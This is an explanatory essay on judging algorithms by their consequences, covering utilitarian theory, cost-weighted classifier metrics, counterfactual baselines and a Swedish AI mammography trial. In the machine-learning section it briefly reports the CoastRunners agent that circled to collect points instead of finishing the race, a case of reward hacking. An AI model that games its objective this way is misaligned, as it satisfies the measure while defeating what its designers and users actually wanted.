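# Judging algorithms by their consequences: metrics, system boundaries and limits

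## The parts of a consequentialist evaluation

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act, a rule or an institution depends only on how good its outcomes are. Utilitarianism, the best known of these theories, values an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare, counted impartially. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave utilitarianism its classic form in Britain between the 1780s and the early twentieth century. A consequentialist judges an algorithm by what happens to people because someone uses it, such as who gets a loan or a hospital bed and how their lives go afterwards. The designers' intentions matter only through these effects.

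Consequentialism differs from other theories in how it explains why breaking a promise is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains, a classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of the harm it causes, and gives no separate weight to the fact that someone promised.

Utilitarians judge a policy by its effect on total welfare, so a minority's large losses can outweigh a majority's small gains. Suppose a policy gives 90 people one unit of welfare each and takes 20 units from each of 10 others. A utilitarian rejects it because total welfare falls by 110 units, even though nine people in ten gain. Utilitarianism is often summed up as "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", which is misleading in such cases.

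### Three claims inside utilitarianism

In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams separated utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism, in this narrow use of the word, is the claim that people should choose actions by the states of affairs that follow from them. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that the right measure of that goodness is the sum of individual welfare.

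Sen and Williams treated each claim as a ban on using certain information. Take a bank that turns down 100 applicants. A full description would cover their plans, their dealings with the bank and the reasons for each refusal. Welfarism keeps only 100 numbers, one for each person's welfare. Sum-ranking replaces those numbers with their total, which leaves no record of who got what. Consequentialism judges acts by the states they lead to, so the same information is missing when acts are judged, and who did what to whom has no importance of its own. Sen and Williams complained that people then count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. A utilitarian can reply that plans and attachments still matter because they affect how lives go. Sen and Williams accepted that they usually do, but doubted that their effect on welfare measures their importance.

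Few objections apply to all three claims. Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) points out that a welfarist need not add up welfare and can instead rank states by the welfare of the worst-off person. Someone who drops welfarism can remain a consequentialist and include freedom, knowledge or fairness among the goods to promote. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), a theory that merely lists fairness among its goods no longer explains what fairness is or why it matters. The first claim alone rules out very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts as consequentialist even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

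### The formulas

The computer scientists Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, wrote the theory out in the notation of machine learning. Let A be the set of available actions and v the evaluation function, the rule that gives each outcome a value. If every action had one certain outcome, the best action would be the one whose outcome has the highest v. Since outcomes are uncertain, Card and Smith use expected value:

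a* = argmax over a in A of Σ p(c | a) · v(c)

Here c is a possible outcome, p(c | a) is the probability that c follows from action a, and Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes". "Argmax" selects the action for which the quantity is greatest, so a* is the action with the highest expected value. The outcome c includes all consequences, however remote. This is act consequentialism, which judges one act at a time.

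Rule consequentialism judges sets of rules by their results, and then judges acts by the best set. Card and Smith call a set of rules a policy, written π. For each state of the world, a policy gives the probability of taking each action. The best policy is

π* = argmax over π in Π of the expected value of [v(s₁) + δ·v(s₂) + δ²·v(s₃) + …]

Π is the set of available policies, and s₁, s₂, s₃ are the states of the world at successive steps while a policy is in force. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later state. Only the first state counts when δ is 0, and every state counts in full when δ is 1. When δ is 0.9, a benefit that arrives ten steps later keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

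Neither formula contains an account of what makes a state valuable. Utilitarians supply one with a third:

v(s) = Σ wₑ(s), added up over every e in E

E is the set of beings who count, which may include animals as well as humans, and wₑ(s) is the welfare of being e in state s. Valuing a state only by the welfare of these beings is welfarism, and adding up their welfare with Σ is sum-ranking.

The act and policy formulas can seem equivalent. If Π contains every possible policy, the best one takes the best act in each state, assuming later choices are equally good. Critics of rule consequentialism make a similar argument. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, repeats their charge that the theory collapses into act consequentialism, and that anyone who resists the collapse by keeping to a rule when breaking it would do more good is guilty of "rule worship".

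The two do come apart when rules have effects beyond the acts they produce. People who know a rule can plan around it, and rules cost something to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a complicated moral code is worth 5 units more than a simple one once everybody has accepted it. Teaching the complicated code costs 7 units and teaching the simple one costs 1, so the simple code wins by a single unit. A bank faces similar arithmetic when it chooses between a short scorecard that staff and applicants understand and a more accurate model that few of them can follow. (A bank's lending policy is a rule only in Card and Smith's broad sense. Philosophers who defend rule consequentialism usually have in mind a moral code that most of a society accepts.)

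### A lending algorithm, and what the formulas leave open

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to score applicants for small-business loans, and one applicant's score implies a 90 per cent chance of repayment. Suppose also that a repaid loan is worth 10 units to the bank and a default costs it 60. Approval then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Refusal is worth 0, so the bank should approve the loan.

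That sum counted only the bank. For the applicant, a successful business is worth 20 units, and a default, which would take the family home, is worth −250. With both parties in E, the same formula gives 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 310 = −4 for approval, so the bank should refuse. If E also includes the neighbours, who would gain 5 units from a thriving shop, the total is 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 310 = 0.5, and approval is again slightly better than refusal.

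The probabilities are just as open to dispute. If the true chance of repayment is 85 per cent, the bank can expect to lose money on the loan even by its own narrow measure. The bank will have trouble estimating that chance because, as Card and Smith note, a lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The evaluation also depends on values. Somebody has to judge how bad losing a home is compared with a bank's loss of 60, since no measurement yields the figure of 250. Card and Smith conclude that no evaluation function will be acceptable to everyone, and that promoting one as correct is a political act. Utilitarians need not accept so strong a conclusion, since disagreement about welfare does not prove that every answer is equally good. Even so, a bank that adopts one set of weights takes a side in that disagreement.

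Limiting the bank to "approve or refuse" is already a choice about what goes into A. The bank might also offer a smaller loan without the house as security, ask a loan officer to take a second look, or do without the algorithm. Any of these could have better consequences than both options in the sum above. What belongs in A also depends on who is choosing. Card and Smith compare a person whose relative asks for money, an executive who sets a bank's policy, and a legislator who decides which policies banks may use. The executive has to work within the law, while the legislator can change it but has to predict how banks will respond, and they will look for profit within the letter of any new rule. Choosing for society as a whole is harder still, because talking about "the" best choice assumes that a single body makes it, which Sen and Williams regarded as a substantive political assumption.

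The evaluation also depends on the time span it covers. A loan that strains a household in its first year may pay for an education that raises its income for decades, and easy credit that seems generous now may ruin the borrower later. A bank that checks only whether its approvals look right on the day it makes them in effect sets δ to 0. One of Card and Smith's criticisms of common fairness measures in machine learning is that they do the same.

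### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Most consequentialists offer these formulas as a standard of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, and leave open the decision procedure, the method people should use when they choose. The formulas would be impossible to follow as instructions, since nobody can trace every consequence of a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but a golfer need not calculate forces before a shot.

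The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four consequentialist reasons to avoid calculating results case by case. People often lack the information. Getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, particularly when they are in a hurry or have an interest in the answer. Finally, if everyone knew that others would break promises whenever they calculated that doing so would have better results, trust might fail, though the philosophers Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would survive. A loan officer who worked out the social good afresh for each applicant would run into at least the first three problems. So a person may consistently hold that the best act is the one with the best results and that loan officers should follow fixed criteria. That person would then use results to choose between sets of criteria.

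Computers make the calculation easier, but some problems are still too large for them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a salad bar where the taste of each ingredient depends on what else is in the bowl. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 different salads, and imagining them all at one a second would take about 34 years. Loans can interact in the same way. Either of two bakeries on one street might succeed alone, but both might fail if the bank funds both. If any combination of loans could have any value, the bank can be sure of finding the best one only by checking them all, and each additional applicant doubles the number to check. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 applicants and more than 36 years for 60, so in practice a bank settles for a rule that does well enough.

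Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's actual or expected results make it right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some call her act wrong but blameless, while others call it right because she had good reason to expect it to help. On the second view, a sound decision to lend is still sound if the borrower defaults.

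An evaluation based on expected consequences must specify whose expectations count. The p in Card and Smith's formula is the true probability, but a bank has only an estimate. If the bank were judged by its own beliefs, it could excuse a bad decision by pointing to its careless model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a rule consequentialist would base the probabilities on the evidence available at the time, whether or not the decision-maker has considered it. That seems the better test for judging an institution.

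### Rival theories

Deontological, or duty-based, theories hold that some acts are forbidden or required whatever the outcome. In Card and Smith's notation, these duties are constraints that remove options from A or Π before any maximising. Some religious restrictions on moneylending work like this, as would a rule that a bank must never use an applicant's religion to predict repayment. No gain can outweigh a constraint, whereas if v included a penalty of 1,000 units for using religion, a gain of 1,001 would outweigh it.

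Consequentialists ask where such constraints come from, and why anyone should respect one when breaking it would leave people better off. Deontologists often answer that people have rights that no total benefit can override. The two sides may still agree on a bank's rules, since a rule consequentialist can support the ban on using religion because of its likely effects. They disagree if good evidence shows that the ban does more harm than good.

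In social contract theories, the right rules are those that free and reasonable people would agree to live under. In John Rawls's version, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. Someone choosing lending rules this way would not know whether they would be a shareholder or an applicant with no credit history.

### The likeness to machine learning

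In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Card and Smith observe that with a finite set of states and actions, the policy formula above is the same as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems. The reward takes the place of v. For this reason, *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) treats consequentialism as the most straightforward moral theory to code, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, expected maximising theories to fit such systems more easily than theories built on rights.

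Roff takes the likeness too far by describing a reinforcement learner as a hedonistic act utilitarian, with reward in the place of pleasure. The program chooses actions by their results, as utilitarianism does, but it does not necessarily share welfarism or sum-ranking, because the reward can be anything a designer writes down, such as points in a game or a bank's profit.

Gabriel cites an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points, never finishing the race. The agent succeeded in maximising its score, but that was the wrong objective. Similarly, a lending model whose only objective is to avoid defaults achieves it perfectly by refusing every applicant.

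Designers could instead try to have a program learn the right objective from people, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Gabriel argues that someone must still decide whose behaviour to learn from, and that facts about what people do cannot establish what they ought to do, since people may be mistaken. A model trained on a bank's past decisions, for example, learns what its loan officers did, including anything they did badly.

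The form of the objective is also a moral choice. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that some common goals cannot be expressed as a single numerical reward. Its method uses the reward for the agent's mission and a separate logical constraint for the norm the agent must obey.

Card and Smith also doubt that reinforcement learning is practical for most public policy. It generally needs a stable environment, a limited set of actions, a clear reward and a great deal of data, and they expect most areas of policy to offer none of these. It also relies on experiments, which can hurt people. A bank could approve some loans at random to find out who repays, but much of the harm would fall on borrowers who could not afford the loans.

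## From counting errors to weighing their costs

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into yes and no, for example by whether a patient has an illness. A false positive is a wrong yes, such as an alarm about a healthy patient, and a false negative is a wrong no, such as a missed illness. Many researchers score a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, but a consequentialist scores it by the results of the decisions people make with it.

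The two methods can rank the same tests differently. Suppose a hospital tries two tests on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Test A misses 40 of the ill patients and raises 45 false alarms, so its accuracy is 91.5 per cent. Test B misses 10 and raises 135 false alarms, so its accuracy is 85.5 per cent. A is more accurate, but it leaves four times as many ill patients undetected. Declaring every patient healthy would also be more accurate than B, at 90 per cent.

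### The cost ratio

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of errors with a cost. It starts from a model that Ångström published in 1922 for weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs an amount C whether or not the storm comes, and failing to act before a storm costs a larger amount L. In medicine, C is the burden of treatment and L is the harm of leaving the illness untreated.

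Even a perfect forecaster pays C before every real storm, so Flores and colleagues subtract that unavoidable cost and set L to 1. A false positive then costs c, which is C divided by L, and a false negative costs 1 − c. Correct decisions cost nothing. The number c is the cost ratio. When c is 0.1, a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and when c is 0.5 the two are equally bad. The average loss per patient is

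loss = c × (false positives ÷ patients) + (1 − c) × (false negatives ÷ patients)

At c = 0.1, test A has a loss of 0.1 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 0.040 = 0.0405. Test B has a loss of 0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.0225, so B is better. At c = 0.5, the losses are 0.0425 for A and 0.0725 for B, so A is better. The tests tie at c = 0.25. B finds 30 more ill patients than A but raises 90 more false alarms, or three for each additional patient found. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed illness is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

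Many classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed illness has a loss of 1 − c. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of patients given a 20 per cent risk are ill, the best threshold is c. For a patient whose risk is p, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, and no treatment has an expected loss of p × (1 − c). The two are equal when p = c. For a doctor who thinks a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1, so the doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent.

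The same rule explains why the bank's decision changed in the lending example. If the bank counts only its own losses and gains, it loses 60 on a default and forgoes 10 by refusing a good borrower, so c is 60/70 and it should lend when the chance of repayment is above 85.7 per cent. Counting the applicant's stake as well raises that threshold to 91.2 per cent, and also counting the neighbours' stake lowers it to 89.9 per cent. The bank should therefore lend to an applicant with a 90 per cent chance of repaying if it counts only itself, refuse if it also counts the applicant, and lend if it counts the neighbours too.

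### Cost ratios inside common metrics

Accuracy has a cost ratio built into it, c = C/L = 0.5. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy equals 1 minus twice the loss at that ratio, which for test A gives 1 − 2 × 0.0425 = 0.915. A court that picked a sentencing tool by its accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may kill and unnecessary treatment may cause erectile dysfunction, setting c to 0.5 amounts to calling erectile dysfunction half as bad as death.

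Accuracy can fall even when a model improves. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. ADNEX underestimated the risks. Correcting them lowered accuracy at the recommended 10 per cent threshold, because more women with benign tumours now had estimated risks above it. But the corrected estimates also identified more of the cancers, which matters more at that threshold than avoiding false positives.

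Net benefit uses a single cost ratio that the evaluator chooses explicitly. It is the share of patients who are true positives minus c/(1 − c) times the share who are false positives. At c = 0.1, test A scores 0.060 − 0.045/9 = 0.055 and test B scores 0.090 − 0.135/9 = 0.075. B has the same net benefit as a test that finds 75 ill patients per 1,000 tested with no false positives. For any given c, net benefit and the loss formula rank tests in the same order.

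The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and also comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. It too is an average of losses. Suppose doctors' cost ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every doctor whose c is below s treats a healthy patient with a predicted risk of s, at a loss of c, which averages s²/2 over all the doctors. Every doctor whose c is above s leaves an ill patient with the same predicted risk untreated, at a loss of 1 − c, which averages (1 − s)²/2 over all the doctors. Doubling these averages gives the squared gaps, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over all cost ratios from 0 to 1. (The main text of Flores and colleagues drops the factor of two, but their proof keeps it.) Log loss, a related score that many programmers use to train models, gives more weight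 to cost ratios near 0 and 1.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to averaging the loss over cost ratios drawn from the classifier's own predictions. AUC therefore includes a value judgement even though it involves no threshold, and that judgement would differ between two models. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) likens this to choosing a measuring instrument according to the object being measured.

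Hand's result depends on an assumption about how users choose their thresholds. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) notes that under a different assumption, AUC corresponds to a plain average over evenly spread cost ratios. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC more simply, saying that it measures how well a model separates ill from healthy patients and was never meant to reflect costs. They also show why AUC cannot establish that a model is useful. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors would then advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

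F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of ill patients found, and ignores healthy patients who are correctly cleared. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 medical papers mentioning the F score for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. In their cancer example, with 20 per cent of patients ill, F1 ranked four tests in almost the reverse of the order implied by the costs they stated. A weighting factor can make F1 favour tests that miss fewer patients, but the right setting changes with how common the illness is.

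The choice of metric decides which of the two tests wins:

| Metric | Test A | Test B | Better test | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 85.5% | A | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.585 | 0.554 | A | none fixed in advance |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.145 | A | all from 0 to 1, equally |
| AUC | 0.775 | 0.875 | B | 0.1, the share of patients who are ill |
| Net benefit at c = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.075 | B | 0.1 |

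The Brier scores here treat each result as a prediction of 0 or 1. The AUC entry holds for tests that give only a yes or a no. Ranking such tests by AUC is the same as setting c to the share of patients who are ill, although that share doesn't measure how bad it is to miss the illness.

### Which metrics researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on general machine learning; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to determine whether each paper involved a yes-or-no classifier and to list the metrics. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed the papers Haiku had selected, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

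Among papers with such classifiers, 55.8 per cent at ICML and 61.3 per cent at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8 per cent reported AUC and 33.6 per cent accuracy. Fewer than 15 per cent used the Brier score or log loss. That last figure may be too low, because the metric names Haiku could use in its final summary did not include the Brier score or net benefit.

Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers' metrics rarely match the decisions their models will serve. The survey supports this conclusion less firmly than it supports the counts. Sonnet's classifications suggested that most papers concerned separate decisions about each case, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. Many conference papers also compare training methods on standard datasets without a particular decision in mind, and using accuracy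 as the metric does less harm there than when a hospital is choosing between two tests.

### The dispute over implausible cost ratios

Flores and colleagues would like the Brier score to be used more. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, had argued that nobody should use it to choose a test for patients. In their hypothetical example, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20 per cent of patients having surgery. Removing the nodes does little harm, but missing the spread lets the cancer return. One test finds 95 per cent of the cases but gives false alarms for half of the patients without spread. The other finds only half of the cases but gives false alarms for 5 per cent of the patients without spread.

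A surgeon would want the test that finds 95 per cent of cancers that have spread. But its Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the other test's 0.14 and worse even than the 0.20 obtained by assuming that no patient's cancer has spread. Net benefit at a 5 per cent threshold ranks the tests as a surgeon would expect, with 0.169 for the test that finds more cases and 0.098 for the other.

The Brier score also treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose true risk is 10 per cent. A prediction of 0 has a better expected score than a prediction of 25 per cent, because it is closer to the true risk. Yet a doctor who treats patients when their risk is above 5 per cent would wrongly send this patient home after the prediction of 0, and would rightly treat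 them after the prediction of 25 per cent.

Flores and colleagues attribute the problem to the range of cost ratios over which the Brier score averages. The full range includes ratios such as 0.9, at which removing healthy lymph nodes would be nine times as bad as missing a cancer. They propose averaging only over a range that experts find plausible, such as 0.05 to 0.2. To do this, an evaluator raises every prediction below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers every prediction above 0.2 to 0.2, because how far a prediction falls outside the range doesn't affect any decision within it. The evaluator then calculates the Brier score of the adjusted predictions, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range.

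In the lymph node example, the bounded score is 0.12 for the test that finds more cases and 0.18 for the other, so the ranking now matches the surgeon's. Across all eight tests, models and default strategies in the example, the ranking almost matches the one given by net benefit at 5 per cent. But the reproduction is flawed, because it gives a model that underestimates risk a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one. The Brier score cannot do this on average, and Assel and colleagues found the opposite.

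The range of thresholds can change which model a hospital should pick. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, and guidelines and studies use risk thresholds of 1.66, 2 or 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they tuned to work well around 2 per cent. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score over thresholds between 1.66 and 3 per cent.

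The two sides are now fairly close. Assel and colleagues had said that they were not arguing against the Brier score in general, which they used themselves in the early stages of building models, and that a version that included the costs of errors might work well. The remaining disagreement is about averaging. Users of net benefit usually plot it as a curve, with one value for each threshold. Some average it, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does over thresholds between 5 and 50 per cent. Flores and colleagues object that net benefit is measured in units of one correctly treated patient, and that this unit is worth less as treatment becomes more burdensome. An average over different cost ratios therefore combines units of different value.

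A bounded score avoids that problem but can still hide a conflict. If doctors' cost ratios run evenly from 0.1 to 0.4, tests A and B have the same average loss, although a doctor at 0.1 has good reason to choose B and one at 0.4 has good reason to choose A. A curve would show both facts. A single score is more useful when a hospital has to buy one test for everybody.

### What a single cost ratio assumes

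The formula uses the same c for every patient, but patients who value survival equally may differ in the side effects they would accept for it. If a model outputs probabilities, each patient can apply a personal threshold, and an average over cost ratios then describes a population with mixed preferences. The average is valid only if preferences are unrelated to risk. If the people most at risk are also the most afraid of the illness, the average uses the wrong weights.

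Evaluators also need to know c, at least roughly. Assel and Vickers reply that nobody can use a risk prediction without a threshold, since a doctor who cannot say whether a 10 per cent risk is high or low cannot act on it. Doctors must therefore adopt some cost ratio, but they may adopt different ones. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. A doctor with a 5 per cent threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one with a 40 per cent threshold accepts only 1.5.

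Asking patients widens the range further. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, patients and professionals chose between two versions of a bowel cancer scan, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, and patients accepted far more than professionals. A quarter of the participants would not trade at all in the cancer scenario, so the median may reflect dread of cancer more than a precise exchange rate.

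Even when the cost ratio is known, the choice of test also depends on how common the illness is where the hospital uses the test. Suppose only 20 patients in 1,000 are ill and each test has the same miss and false-alarm rates as before. A now misses 8 patients and raises 49 false alarms, while B misses 2 and raises 147. At c = 0.1 the losses are 0.0121 for A and 0.0165 for B, so A becomes the better test. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the loss over a range of plausible illness rates.

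The formula adds up errors as if each did the same harm however many others there were, but staff who see too many alarms stop responding to them. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes two university hospitals where doctors overrode 1,183 of 1,302 drug allergy alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since such alerts are often needless. But if staff ignored a third of test B's alarms at random, 30 of the 90 ill patients it detects would go untreated. B's loss at c = 0.1 would double to 0.045, higher than A's 0.0405 if staff still acted on all of A's alarms.

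Errors also do more harm when they fall on the same person. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 100 of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, about one applicant is rejected by all three. If they all use the same program, 100 are. There are 300 errors either way, so the formula gives the same loss. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls rejection by every system "systemic failure" and compares how often it happens with how often it would happen if the systems' errors were independent.

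Decisions also depend on one another when places are limited. An intensive care unit with 20 free beds can admit only 20 patients, however many score above a threshold. If a better model leads the unit to admit one more ill patient, the unit must admit one fewer patient who did not need a bed. This removes one false positive and one false negative, saving c + (1 − c) = 1 whatever the value of c. Flores and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed number of places, the best model is the one that identifies the largest number of ill patients. When the number of places varies, they recommend measures of ranking such as AUC.

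Finally, a cost ratio worked out for the person classified leaves out the decision's effects on other people. Suppose an untreated infection is 19 times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, which puts the threshold at 5 per cent. Each course also helps resistant bacteria to spread. If that harms other people as much as an unnecessary course harms the patient, the best threshold doubles to 10 per cent, because the harm to others arises even when the patient is ill. An evaluator can add this harm to the calculation if it is the same for every course, but the harm from resistance depends on how many courses all doctors prescribe. Unlike a patient, who can weigh both errors and choose a threshold, a judge deciding on preventive custody has to choose one for two people whose interests conflict, because a false positive harms the person detained and a false negative harms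 a victim.

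## Comparing a system with what would happen without it

A loss formula can rank two tests, but it cannot show whether using either of them does any good. The consequence of using a system is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. An evaluator therefore has to choose a baseline, either no algorithm or the best available alternative.

Suppose 1,000 people have been arrested and released, and 200 of them would miss their court date if the court did nothing more. The court buys a risk score and demands cash bail from people with high scores, and only 150 miss their date. Compared with doing nothing, using the score prevented 50 missed dates. But a simple rule, such as demanding bail from anyone who had missed a date before, might have reduced the number to 155, in which case using the score prevented only five more. If text-message reminders would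 also have reduced it to 150, the court jailed people who could not pay bail without preventing any more missed dates than the reminders would have.

The right baseline depends on the question. To find out what the score changed, an evaluator has to work out what the court would have done without it. To judge whether the court should keep the score, the evaluator has to compare it with the best alternative open to the court, including options nobody there had considered, such as reminders.

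Without an algorithm, public offices usually rely on rules and staff judgement. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Using outcomes from before the algorithm was adopted as a substitute is convenient but risky, since Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often arrive together with other reforms. They cite a 67 per cent fall in pretrial detention after New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but the state also almost stopped using cash bail at the same time.

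### Why the person at highest risk may not be the one to help

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with an intervention and Y(0) for their outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person. A randomised trial assigns the intervention at random, which makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. The untreated group then shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention.

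Most risk scores estimate only Y(0), the outcome without the intervention. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a student who will probably leave school because of a planned move to another city. Suppose 100 such students each have an 80 per cent chance of leaving, which tutoring lowers to 78 per cent. Another 100 are struggling with the work and each have a 40 per cent chance, which tutoring lowers to 15 per cent. A school with 100 tutoring places can expect to prevent two departures by tutoring the students at highest risk, or 25 by tutoring the struggling students. More accurate risk estimates would not help, because 80 and 40 per cent are already correct.

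Past data can also hide what an intervention achieves. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better care lowered their risk. If a hospital stopped doing this because of the low scores, it would lose the reduction in risk that produced them.

Some decisions need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, so a good weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems are like this, and gave hip and knee replacements as an example. Patients who die within a year of surgery benefit little from it. The researchers estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to people at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile operations,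 but would also delay surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived past the first year.

Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people lose an operation for each futile one avoided, but this leaves out the lower-risk patients who would have the operations instead. Their other objection, that the model predicts death and not benefit, is still valid. Two patients with the same chance of surviving the year may differ greatly in how much pain a new hip would spare them.

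Forecasting the right outcome helps only if someone acts differently because of the forecast and the new action works. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to programmes and mostly ignored it. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout appears to have had little or no effect on students, according to one study. By contrast, a data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The scheme combined predictions with advice, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

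*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a similar example from medicine, a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the best evidence about a medical algorithm in use comes from a Swedish trial that randomly divided 105,934 women between two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

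Screening with the software found 80.5 per cent of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, against 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the software did not raise the rate of false alarms. Sánchez adds that it cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as they had set out to do, but did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

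The rise in sensitivity does not by itself show that women benefited. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Because the groups were alike, they should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Chance aside, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 are cancers that had not yet come to light in the control group, or never would have. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment for a disease that would have done no harm. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, so it would have risen to about 78 per cent even if interval cancers had not fallen at all.

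*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* counts the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That makes early detection plausible, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, since cancers that the software merely found early should later appear in the control group too.

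The result also depends on the Swedish baseline of two readers. Two radiologists interviewed in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026) note that American clinics normally use one reader. Such a clinic could not save work by dropping a second reading. It might find more additional cancers than the Swedish clinics did, since one reader probably misses more cancers than two readers do, but the trial can't show how many.

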